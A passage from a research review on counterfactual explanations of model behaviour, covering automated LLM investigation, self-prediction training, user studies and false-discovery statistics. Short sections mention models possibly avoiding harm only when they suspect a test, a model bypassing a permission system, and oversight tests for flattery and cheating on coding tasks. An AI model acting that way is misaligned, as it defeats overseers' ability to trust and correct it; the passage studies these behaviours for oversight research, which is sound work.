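| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly worsened Gemini's performance. A second target model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result. Allowing up to ten consultations made no difference, nor did an overnight attempt by another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the instructions for each tool.

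The predictors did take the tools' output into account. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that phrase, which suggested a memorised association, and the predictor then correctly predicted that Gemma would repeat the error without the surrounding code. In another case, Gemma had to call a tool for Twitch, a video-streaming site, and supplied the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the autoencoder's output mentioned famous streamers, the predictor concluded that Gemma had recalled a celebrity's name, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

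The autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that edits wouldn't matter, so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that worked and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Across the whole set, these gains and losses cancelled out. The tool's output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but knowing that the model represents both doesn't show that one caused the other. Among 479 true claims that Karvonen and colleagues checked, only three had any output stating that causal link.

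How far this result extends is debatable. Anyone who can run the target model can test the edit directly, so the experiment stands in for harder cases where direct testing isn't possible. CHIVE's behaviours are also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. The experiment excluded tools that alter activations, because using them comes close to testing the edit directly. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict from reading alone.

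A commentary in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, describes a setting where the tools may be more useful. A model might refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test, without saying so. To check this, an analyst would need a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion, which is very hard to build when the harm is, for example, killing someone. This is a fair defence of the tools, but it relies on the cases where their value is hardest to check.

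Anthropic does use these tools in such cases, in the safety reports it publishes with new models. It might report, for instance, that a model regarded its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it not regarded the bypass as legitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence for now.

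### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. After one of its own responses, each model had to predict whether a given edit would have changed the behaviour. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which was given the same transcripts.

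The skill carried over to a task that wasn't in the training data. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a user's opinion about who is in the wrong in a family quarrel, and ask the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, even though it had improved at ranking likely cases above unlikely ones.

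A model could learn this by studying its own record, as an outsider might, or by using information about its internal state that outsiders lack, which researchers call privileged access. To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access.

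*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. Qwen3.6-27B learned to answer questions about its own conduct through a separate "observer" role. Its average AUROC was 0.907 on tests of whether the model had, for example, flattered a user or cheated on a coding task. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, but they may have been poor monitors, since a different outside model with no such training scored 0.828. The tests also covered what the model had done, not which edit would have changed its behavior. CHIVE-style data was used only in a later stage of training, which taught the observer to reason before answering. That stage raised its score with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, still below its score without reasoning.

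Asking a model for an explanation in its own words is more useful than asking about one edit at a time, because it could reveal a cause that nobody had considered, but it is also harder to get right. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently described specific edits that often didn't work.

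Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had more success with ordinary, untrained explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two details. Their measure is the share of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

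Explanations from the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy by 11% to 37% of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 80% to 84% is a gain of 0.04/0.20, or 20%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which is some evidence of self-knowledge. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but when the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

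Karvonen and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. A patient record has a few fields, and an explanation that names the important ones will answer most questions about similar patients. A long conversation offers many more possible causes.

### Asking the model for the edit

Asking the model itself for an edit that would change its answer would take less computation than using an agent to search for one. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven models on six datasets. Each model answered a question, rewrote it to obtain a different answer, and then answered the rewritten question in a fresh conversation.

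One Llama model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Most counterfactuals for mathematics problems failed, with validity ranging from 0% to 13%. Validity was higher for film reviews, from 42% to 99%, because a swap such as "gripping" for "dull" is usually enough to change the sentiment.

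The fresh conversation was essential. When the earlier exchange stayed in the context, one Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%, probably because the model just repeated the number it had been told to aim for.

High validity can also be uninformative. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* used tasks with only two to four features, so each model could be tested on every possible combination to find the smallest edit that changed its prediction as required. Models found that edit less than 3% of the time when they weren't asked to keep the edit small. When OpenAI's o3 had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases, which is valid but reveals almost nothing about where its decision boundary lies. Even when asked for the smallest edit, models found it only about 15% of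 the time.

The reasoning models measured distance almost perfectly in a separate test, so that doesn't seem to be the problem. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer, and wrote as if some other model would make the prediction. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answer raised its validity only from 21% to 23%.

Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that their smaller models tended to do better, but their main table shows the larger model ahead in 12 of 18 comparisons within the same family. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the key evidence before editing.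 The edits became smaller and closer to the words that people considered important, but they changed the prediction less reliably overall.

None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026, so current models may have improved. CHIVE depends less on whether they have, because its agent runs each edit and tries another when a guess fails.

### Guessing causes and choosing between them

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a frontier model can already guess the likely causes of most behaviours, and that the hard part is telling which guess is right. They are responding to a common defence of activation-reading tools, which is that the tools can supply hypotheses even if they aren't reliable enough to confirm them.

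They tested this on the four case studies in the paper that introduced the natural-language autoencoder. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before that paper appeared, for the five most likely causes. Each model tried ten times. The last two columns show how many attempts included the published cause in the first three guesses.

| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
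|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to an English prompt | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies | 10 | 6 |
| Reports the right result although a calculator tool returned a wrong one | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model had a rhyme in mind before it began the line | 8 | 10 |
| Repeats a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | The model had memorised a wrong answer | 10 | 10 |

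Four cases are a small basis for a general claim, and all of them come from one paper, whose authors probably chose examples that readers would find easy to follow. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and could have unintentionally hinted at them. The results do show that nobody needed the tool to think of these four causes. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will rarely fail to find an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses, but they haven't tested that. CHIVE's records can't settle it either, because they contain only causes that an Opus model thought of.

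There is much better evidence that choosing is hard. When Opus 4.8 judged the 1,294 Gemma claims from the transcript alone, it got about a quarter of them wrong, and the false claims were all ideas that the investigating agent had considered worth testing. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

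Popularity and position are both easy guesses, and someone reading the transcript would favour popularity, but a single edit showed that position mattered more. Choosing between causes is therefore hard mainly when you can't run the edit. For CHIVE, a round of 10 to 15 edits costs less than a dollar in agent fees. However, several causes can pass the same test.

### What people still decide

In CHIVE, people decide what is worth explaining. Karvonen and colleagues built up a pool of 185 worked examples to steer the screening model away from dull behaviours, and each request now includes five of them. "Unexpected" therefore means unexpected by the standards of the people who approved those examples. Karvonen and colleagues say the same system could look for flattery or for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, but someone would have to decide what counts as a good example of each.

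People also decide what the search leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues dropped very short prompts because they tend to produce generic behaviour, and very long ones because they cost more to investigate. The 30% minimum also excludes rare failures, which may be the ones a safety team cares about most. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of responses, more than half of all batches of 30 responses won't contain it. Studying it would require paying for far more responses to each prompt.

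The investigation itself needs less supervision. Qwen3.5-397B successfully investigated its own behaviour at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a weaker investigator doesn't make the labels less valid, because they come from new responses, not the agent's opinion. This argument holds only if the frozen question measures the right thing. A person who read the randomNum question before the experiments began could have noticed that it counts silence as a correct answer, and had it changed while that was still allowed.

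## Does exploring many counterfactuals help people understand a system?

Designers of interactive tools usually assume that people learn more about a system when they steer the search themselves. This is hard to test because people with more controls usually also see more information, and either could explain a better result. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of control and information in a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe, reported in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*.

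### Control without extra information

Sixty-four students of technical subjects spent 30 minutes with a classifier trained on invented data. Its features had letters instead of names, so the students could not use prior knowledge of a subject such as loans. Features A, B and C determined the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. Participants could select any of ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked.

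Kölmel and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the tool. In the fixed version, the search settings never changed. In the randomised version, the software chose new settings for each request, which made some features more likely to change and excluded others. In the user-controlled version, participants chose these settings with sliders. Everyone then took a test in which they had to identify the features that mattered, classify new cases and pick changes that would reverse a classification.

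| Average result | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds spent per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Test score (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Letting people control the search doubled how much they explored, but it didn't improve their test scores or satisfaction by more than chance could explain. They also found the work more demanding and frustrating than people using the fixed version did. With only about 21 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the results make it unlikely that user control adds more than about 0.6 points out of ten.

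People with the fixed version explored least but felt they understood the algorithm best. Kölmel and colleagues suggest this is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something complicated until they have to deal with its details. People who have barely explored a model may therefore feel more confident that they understand it than people who have explored it thoroughly.

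The test was fairly easy, which left little room for improvement. The versions also gave only roughly equal information, since the fixed one always searched with the same settings and probably produced less varied sets. This difference should have helped the other two versions, so it doesn't explain why they failed to do better. The sliders may have caused some of the frustration. One passage in the paper says that raising a slider made a feature less likely to change, while another implies the opposite, and both say that the lowest setting excluded the feature. If the first passage is right, lowering a slider made a feature more likely to change until the lowest setting, where it stopped changing altogether.

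### More examples and wider ranges

In *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) tested whether people learn more from many counterfactuals than from one. The results cover 109 people in Paris who knew little about AI or finance. All of them read about a fictional freelance designer whose loan application a model had rejected. A third saw one counterfactual, a third saw 23, and a third saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, such as filters and feasibility ratings.

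On seven questions that everyone had enough information to answer, people with one counterfactual averaged 4.2 right. Those with 23 averaged 5.1, and those who also had the comparison tools averaged 5.0. The tools didn't help on the full set of 14 questions either. Only people with both the 23 counterfactuals and the tools were significantly more satisfied than people with one counterfactual. Even so, 65 of the 109 participants said in their written answers that they were dissatisfied.

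In their written answers, fifteen people with 23 counterfactuals also made a new kind of mistake: they thought they could combine changes from different counterfactuals. One thought the best way to get the loan was to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, which came from three separate counterfactuals. Each was supposed to be enough by itself, and nobody had checked whether the combination was valid. But people with many counterfactuals relied less on their own theories. Of the 35 people with one counterfactual, 21 added explanations based on personal beliefs, compared with 15 of those with 23 and 11 of those who also had the tools.

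A single counterfactual can also convey more if it gives a range for each feature, as FACET's regions do. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested this online with 252 people who acted as rejected loan applicants. Some saw exact values, such as an income of $854, and others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. Both groups then answered 12 questions about which changes would win approval, whether a new application would succeed, and which small change could turn an approval back into a rejection.

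People shown ranges got 9.2 questions right on average, against 5.5 for people shown exact values. Guessing would probably get 4 to 5 right, so the exact values helped little with these questions. Ranges also substantially increased satisfaction and self-rated understanding, and slightly increased trust. Using number lines instead of sentences made no clear difference to understanding, but people who saw number lines finished about two minutes sooner.

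This is the largest difference in any of these experiments, but the choice of questions partly explains it, because a range directly shows which values are acceptable. Of the 125 people given exact values, 45 said they judged applications by how close they seemed to the example. The experiment therefore shows that people need and can use the extra information in a range, but not that they understood why the model made its decisions.

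In this experiment, people who felt confident and thought they understood the system tended to score higher, unlike in Karlsruhe. However, the analysis combined people who saw ranges with people who saw exact values. Seeing ranges raised confidence, self-rated understanding and scores, which could produce the correlation even if people judged their own understanding poorly.

### The same change for similar cases

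Another approach is to make the counterfactuals for similar cases match. The idea came from dairy farmers who were trying out software that predicts disease in cows. They often saw the same prediction for several similar animals and thought that a shared explanation would make patterns easier to spot. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this, called group counterfactuals.

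Their software takes five similar cases and finds the features that their individual counterfactuals change most often. It then tries values for those features from real cases with the opposite outcome, and keeps the values that flip the most predictions. For example, individual counterfactuals might show that a model would have put Tom in the high-income class if he had worked 50 hours a week, Mary if she had worked 62, and Joe if he had worked 45. A group counterfactual would give 50 hours for all three.

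In the experiment, 207 people predicted a model's output for 40 cases, seeing the correct answer and a counterfactual after each one. They then predicted 40 new cases without help. Accuracy on the new cases was 81.6% for people who had seen individual counterfactuals, 83.9% for those who had seen group counterfactuals, and 83.2% for those who had seen group counterfactuals with a hint that the cases belonged together. The differences in accuracy, confidence, satisfaction and trust were not statistically significant.

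Warren and colleagues nevertheless write of "modest but definite improvements", because a separate test found an upward trend across the three conditions. For this test, they ranked the conditions on each of the 40 new cases and assumed that the hint would produce the best results. But people who received the hint were slightly less accurate on average than people who saw group counterfactuals without it. The main comparison is more reliable, and it shows no clear benefit. Accuracy did rise from 79.5% in the first 40 cases to 82.9% in the last 40, but practice alone could explain this, since everyone in the experiment saw counterfactuals.

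### Better results without better understanding

People can benefit from a counterfactual without learning how the system works. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, showed this with an online game in which players feed a pack of imaginary animals. In each of 12 rounds, players choose how much of each of five plants to serve, and the pack grows or shrinks. Half the players regularly saw counterfactuals, feeding choices that would have worked better. The others saw only their own past choices.

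In the first experiment, with 39 players, the growth of a player's pack of animals depended on three plants. One plant helped only when the food contained little of another and plenty of a third. By the last round, none of the players without counterfactuals had grown their pack beyond the minimum of two animals. Players with counterfactuals did much better and were better at naming the plants that mattered.

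The second experiment used 43 new players and a simpler rule involving two plants. Counterfactuals again made the packs grow faster, but this time the players who saw them were no better at naming the relevant plants. Players could do well by copying the suggestions, so pack size is a good measure of whether counterfactuals help people act but a poor measure of understanding. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, people in a later study with the same game learned faster from the closest counterfactuals than from ones the software had selected for plausibility.

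These players had only their own results to compare with, so almost any useful hint might have helped. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) compared counterfactuals with reason codes, simple lists of the features that mattered most, which lenders already use to explain credit scores.

Participants played career advisers to students whose internship applications a model had rejected. Each CV rated four skills from zero to five stars, and each course added a star. A counterfactual gave one set of ratings that would have succeeded, while the reason codes ranked the three most important skills. The advisers had to choose up to four courses that would get the student accepted as soon as possible. In some tasks, the timetable let students complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In others, those courses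 took three semesters, although a different successful plan took two. The model had no data on the timetable, just as a bank's model may have no data on whether an applicant has to look after children.

The table shows the first and third experiments, with 100 and 102 participants. Average semesters include only successful plans.

| Experiment and explanation | Plans accepted | Semesters, suitable timetable | Semesters, conflicting timetable |
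|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

People shown one counterfactual were no better at getting students accepted than people shown reason codes, which list the important skills. When the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual, only about one in ten of their successful plans took two semesters, compared with about half of the successful plans based on reason codes. Most people who saw the counterfactual followed it. Reason codes gave no exact target, so people using them paid more attention to the timetable.

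Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate, but they didn't solve the timetable problem when both took three semesters. In a further set of tasks, where one of the two took only two semesters, people usually chose it, and their plans were faster than those based on reason codes. A second option therefore helps when it happens to suit the person's circumstances. In the second experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of each skill's importance, but the chart was no better than the plain list.

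About three-quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals to reason codes in both the first and third experiments. They liked having exact numbers. But counterfactuals led to slower plans whenever the timetable conflicted with them, so participants' preference is a poor way to choose between explanations.

The experiments show that counterfactuals can lead people to overlook better options, but they do not measure how often this happens, because Upadhyay and colleagues designed the timetables to cause the problem. Their model also gave each skill the same weight for every student, which suits a ranked list. A single list might be misleading for a model in which a feature's importance varies from case to case. Unlike these participants, analysts with an interactive tool can add the missing constraint and search again.

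### Drawing causal conclusions from data

Some researchers use counterfactuals to help people explore data when there is no model to explain. Kaul and colleagues built CoFact, an interactive display that does this. Suppose an analyst selects students who ate lunch after a test and sees that their marks are low. CoFact finds similar students who ate before the test. If their marks are low too, hunger is a less likely cause. "Counterfactual" has a looser meaning here, because the software compares existing records instead of editing an input and rerunning a system.

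Kaul and colleagues found that these comparisons made users more confident about strong relationships and less confident about weak ones. Both changes are in the right direction, but the researchers didn't measure whether users' conclusions were correct. Wang, Borland and Gotz measured this in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024), using static charts with 32 people. Each person saw some charts that showed only a selected subset, some that also showed all the other records, and some that split those other records into similar and dissimilar ones.

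People gave the most correct answers to broad what-if questions, such as how the data would change if people's marital status changed to divorced, when they used the charts with similar records. They took nearly four minutes on average to answer with these charts, compared with just over two minutes with the selected subset alone. Narrower predictions about one variable showed no significant difference overall. People could read simple facts from all the charts almost perfectly.

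People also remembered more datasets when they had seen the similar records, an average of 1.8, compared with 0.4 when they had seen only the subset. However, the paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, while the test statistic beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.34, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

It is also unclear how much these results have to do with causes. The charts showed existing data on topics such as income and credit cards, and nobody had changed anyone's marital status or credit limit to see what would happen. Wang and colleagues checked the narrower predictions against a hidden 5% of the data. Those records show which things occur together, which can differ from what would happen if someone changed one of them. Comparing a record with similar ones is fairer than comparing it with all the others, but people who look alike in the data may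 still differ in unrecorded ways. Neither study counted the false patterns people reported, though other experiments have.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments that found a benefit usually gave one group more information than another. Bove's participants saw either 23 examples or one, and VanNostrand and colleagues' participants saw either ranges or exact values. Players in the Alien Zoo received either suggestions or none. Scores were similar in the Karlsruhe and group-counterfactual experiments, where participants received similar amounts of information. Bove's comparison tools fit this pattern too, because they mostly rearranged examples that people could already see. The evidence therefore supports showing people more relevant facts more strongly than it supports giving them more controls.

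Two studies that Kölmel and colleagues summarise seem to contradict this. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2019) found that sliders improved both actual and self-rated understanding of a university admissions model, though people took longer. Suffian and colleagues (2025) found that people understood more, and were more satisfied and trusting, when they could give feedback on the counterfactuals. Kölmel and colleagues note that in many such comparisons the interactive version also reveals more about the model. If that happened here, these results don't show that control itself helped.

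Task difficulty probably matters too. Test scores in Karlsruhe and accuracy in the group-counterfactual experiment were both around 80%, so even a good explanation had little room to improve them. In the Alien Zoo, counterfactuals improved players' knowledge only under the harder rule. That comparison uses two small experiments with different players, so it is only suggestive.

The best number of counterfactuals is unknown. Bove compared showing one with showing 23, and suggests testing smaller sets because some participants found 23 confusing. Upadhyay and colleagues tested one and two, but in separate experiments with different people. The variety of the counterfactuals might also matter, although Tompkins and colleagues found no benefit from it.

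Differences in audience probably don't explain much of the conflict, because almost all of these participants were novices. The Karlsruhe students knew more about AI than most, but few had heard of counterfactual explanations. A tool that frustrates a beginner for half an hour might still suit an expert who uses it every week to test specific hypotheses.

### Experts and language models

None of these experiments tested professional analysts investigating a model they knew well. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of expert. Upadhyay and colleagues describe interviews by Yacoby and colleagues with judges who assess defendants before trial. The judges at first misunderstood the counterfactuals, and eventually ignored them and relied on their own expertise. Lee and Chew, however, found that clinicians and laypeople were less likely to accept an AI system's wrong assessments when they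 saw counterfactuals than when they saw which features mattered. Both studies concern decisions about individual cases, whereas an analyst wants to know how the system behaves across many cases.

In a study by Hohman and colleagues (2019), data scientists used counterfactuals more than any other feature of an interactive tool. This shows that experts find counterfactuals worth using, but not that experts draw correct conclusions from them.

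The evidence on language models is just as indirect. In a 2024 study that Kölmel and colleagues mention, experts and non-experts rated an interactive counterfactual tool for language models as useful and enjoyable. Such ratings can't replace a test of understanding, especially since most of Upadhyay and colleagues' participants preferred the explanation that sometimes gave them worse results. The findings from experiments with classifiers may not apply to language models, because the classifiers had at most about 20 features and participants had no behaviour rates to interpret.

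A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether choosing the edits to a prompt helps analysts understand a system. Some analysts would choose their own edits, and each would have a partner who saw the same edits and results without choosing any. The analysts and their partners would then predict the effects of new edits. Because they would have the same information, any difference in their scores would show whether choosing the edits helped.

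## How often does a large search produce false findings?

Every edit tested on a language model carries some risk of a false alarm, because the model's responses vary even when nothing relevant has changed. The size of this risk can be calculated. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in half of its responses, and an edit to the prompt doesn't change that rate. An analyst draws 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to the edited one, and looks for a large difference in how often the behaviour appears.

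### The risk from one edit and from fifteen

The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), or 12.9 percentage points for p = 0.5 and n = 30. A shift of 30 points is 2.3 standard errors. Under the normal curve, a shift at least that large in either direction occurs 2.0% of the time.

The exact figure is slightly higher. Suppose we add the number of responses with the behaviour in the first batch to the number without it in the second. Each of the 60 responses has an even chance of being counted, so the total has the same distribution as the number of heads in 60 fair coin tosses. The two rates differ by 30 points or more when this total is at least 39 or at most 21, which happens 2.7% of the time. The normal curve gives a slightly different figure because it treats the counts as continuous, when they actually change in whole steps that are large in small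 batches.

| Responses per version | Apparent shift | Normal approximation | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 points or more | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 50 points or more | 0.011% | 0.013% |
| 10 | 30 points or more | 18% | 26% |
| 10 | 50 points or more | 2.5% | 4.1% |

A 50-point shift is therefore strong evidence with 30 responses but much weaker evidence with 10. False shifts are most common when the true rate is 50%. If the model shows the behaviour in 90% of its responses, a false 30-point shift occurs in only about one in 3,000 edits when each edit is tested with 30 responses.

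If the analyst tries 15 edits that have no effect, each with its own baseline, the chance of at least one false 30-point shift is 26% by the normal approximation and 34% by exact calculation. In practice, analysts usually compare all 15 edits with the same 30 baseline responses, so the comparisons aren't independent. When the baseline count is exactly 15 out of 30, the chance that any of the edits will differ from it by 30 points is only 2%. When the baseline count is 20, each edit has a 10% chance of seeming to cut the rate by 30 points, and the chance that at least one will is 79%. Averaged over all possible baselines, the chance of at least one false shift is 22%.

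Sharing a baseline thus makes an investigation less likely to contain any false findings, but one that does contain them has 1.8 on average, compared with 1.2 if every edit had its own baseline. The expected number is 0.41 per investigation either way. An analyst who sees two or three edits point the same way may take this as corroboration, when one unlucky baseline produced all of the apparent effects.

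### Choosing what to investigate after seeing the numbers

The calculation so far assumes that the analyst chose the behaviour before measuring it. But analysts often choose a behaviour because it appeared in many of the first responses. Some of those counts are high by chance, so the next batch will tend to show a lower rate even if the analyst leaves the prompt unchanged. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

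Selecting prompts because they often showed a behaviour can produce many false findings. For example, if many prompts all produce a behaviour at a true rate of 50%, and an analyst investigates only those where it appeared in at least 20 of 30 responses, about one prompt in twenty qualifies. The average observed baseline among these is 69%, so an edit with no effect will appear to reduce the behaviour by 19 points on average. The chance that one such edit shows a fall of 30 points or more is 16%, compared with 1.4% without the selection. With 15 such edits, the chance that at least one shows a fall that large is 87%.

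Choosing the edit that appears to work best adds a second bias of the same kind. Among 15 edits that have no effect, the lowest measured rate averages 34%, about 16 points below the true rate. An analyst who picks a behaviour because it appears frequent, and then picks the edit with the lowest rate, would see an average fall of 35 points, from 69% to 34%, even though none of the edits had any effect.

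The size of regression to the mean depends on how much the true rates vary between prompts. If they are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, prompts with a baseline of 20 in 30 have an average true rate of 66%, only about one point below the observed rate. The problem is worst for rare behaviours. With a true rate of 10%, about one batch in 500 reaches at least 9 out of 30, so a scan of 5,000 such prompts would turn up about ten behaviours that appear to have a rate of 30% or more, and even an edit with no effect would seem to reduce them. CHIVE's requirement of a 50-point change would exclude these.

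### What people report when nobody checks

These calculations cover only the variation between responses. They leave out what analysts do with what they see, which has been studied mainly with people exploring ordinary data. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) asked 28 people to explore invented datasets and report what they found. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which patterns were real. Over 60% of the reported insights were false.

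Zgraggen (2018) gives a fuller account in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*. The participants were students who had taken at least introductory statistics. They had 15 minutes to explore either 300 or 1,000 records with a drag-and-drop tool that drew bar charts and heat maps. The records described either a shopping website's customers or people's sleep. Participants were asked to report "any reliable observations". Each dataset contained half as many real relationships as attributes, so the shopping data, with 12 attributes, had 6 real relationships among 66 possible pairs, and the sleep data, with 10 attributes, had 5 among 45.

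Participants reported 155 insights. The published averages imply that 91 claimed a pattern that didn't exist, 28 claimed a real one, 35 correctly said that two things were unrelated, and one denied a real relationship. Nearly all the errors were therefore false positives. The average false discovery rate was 74%. The better-known 60% figure is lower because it also counts the correct denials.

Zgraggen recorded participants' eye movements, then watched each session again with the participant and asked what they were looking at and why. This uncovered 620 unreported comparisons, four for every reported insight. For example, a participant might compare two age distributions, see no difference and move on. Someone who reads only the reported insights can't tell how many comparisons the participants made.

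Zgraggen then turned every insight into a formal test. When he ran the tests on the data the participants had explored and corrected only for the number of reported insights, 11% of the findings that passed were false. With new data, or with a correction that also covered the 620 unreported comparisons, the figure was about 5% or 6%. He attributes the higher rate to the comparisons the first correction ignored. The reasoning is sound, but with 28 participants the margin of error on the 11% is about plus or minus 9 percentage points, so the experiment alone doesn't establish that the rate was higher.

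One false finding can also misdirect the rest of a search. For example, one participant wrongly concluded that people who fell asleep faster slept better. She spent the rest of her session looking for what might affect how fast people fall asleep, such as stress and fitness, which she might not have examined otherwise.

The 74% rate depends on the study's conditions. Only about one pair of attributes in ten had a real relationship, so even a careful user would have encountered mostly noise. The tool showed no margins of error, and participants faced no penalty for being wrong. Zgraggen warns that the rate may vary greatly between users, tools and datasets.

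### Penalties and displays of uncertainty

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and Insights* that nobody can call a 60% error rate excessive without knowing how much the mistakes matter. If the students believed that one real discovery outweighed any number of false ones, they were right to report everything they noticed.

In one experiment, 180 people recruited online played a manager deciding which sales regions were profitable on average. Each region had 200 shops, but participants saw the profits of only 20. In each of 30 rounds, they judged 12, 16 or 20 regions, about 30% of which were truly profitable. When they called a region profitable, they gained 50 points if they were right and lost 150 if they were wrong. When they called it unprofitable, they gained 10 points if they were right and lost 40 if they were wrong. The researchers chose these numbers to reward people who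 kept their false discovery rate to 25%.

A third of the participants saw a dot for each shop, a third saw the average profit with a bar for its margin of error, and the rest saw a curve showing how likely each possible average was. Sarma and colleagues compared all three groups with two automatic strategies. The first applied an ordinary significance test to each region separately, and about 45% of its discoveries were false. The second used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests and fewer clear results. Its false discovery rate was between 5% and 17%, depending on the number of regions.

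The false discovery rate was 39% for people who saw bars and 34% for people who saw curves. Both groups did better than the uncorrected test but missed the 25% target. People who saw only dots did worse than the uncorrected test. Most of them counted the dots above and below zero, which ignores how far each dot is from zero. About a third of the people who saw curves finished with a positive average score, close to what the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure achieved, but nobody who saw only dots did. However, people who saw bars or curves overlooked more of the profitable regions.

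Participants seemed to become more cautious in general without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Their false positive rate stayed about the same whether they judged 12 regions or 20, and only two of the 180 described a strategy that accounted for the whole set in advance. More often, participants reacted to a bad score. Some became stricter, but nine said they had resorted to some guessing.

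The experiment doesn't measure the effect of incentives, since everyone played for the same points. It does show that penalties weren't enough to ensure good performance, because the people who saw dots faced the same penalties as everyone else and still did badly. The results are also not closely comparable with those of the earlier study. Sarma and colleagues compare their false discovery rates of 34% and 39% with a rate of 60%, but the matching figure from the students is 74%. False discoveries were also easier to avoid in the sales task, where three regions in ten were profitable, than in the earlier study, where only about one pair of attributes in ten had a real relationship.

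More focused questions may also reduce errors. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Battle and Heer in which people used the program Tableau to answer set questions, such as which of four aircraft parts seemed to get damaged most often. At most 25% of the answers were wrong.

### Forking paths in human and AI analysis

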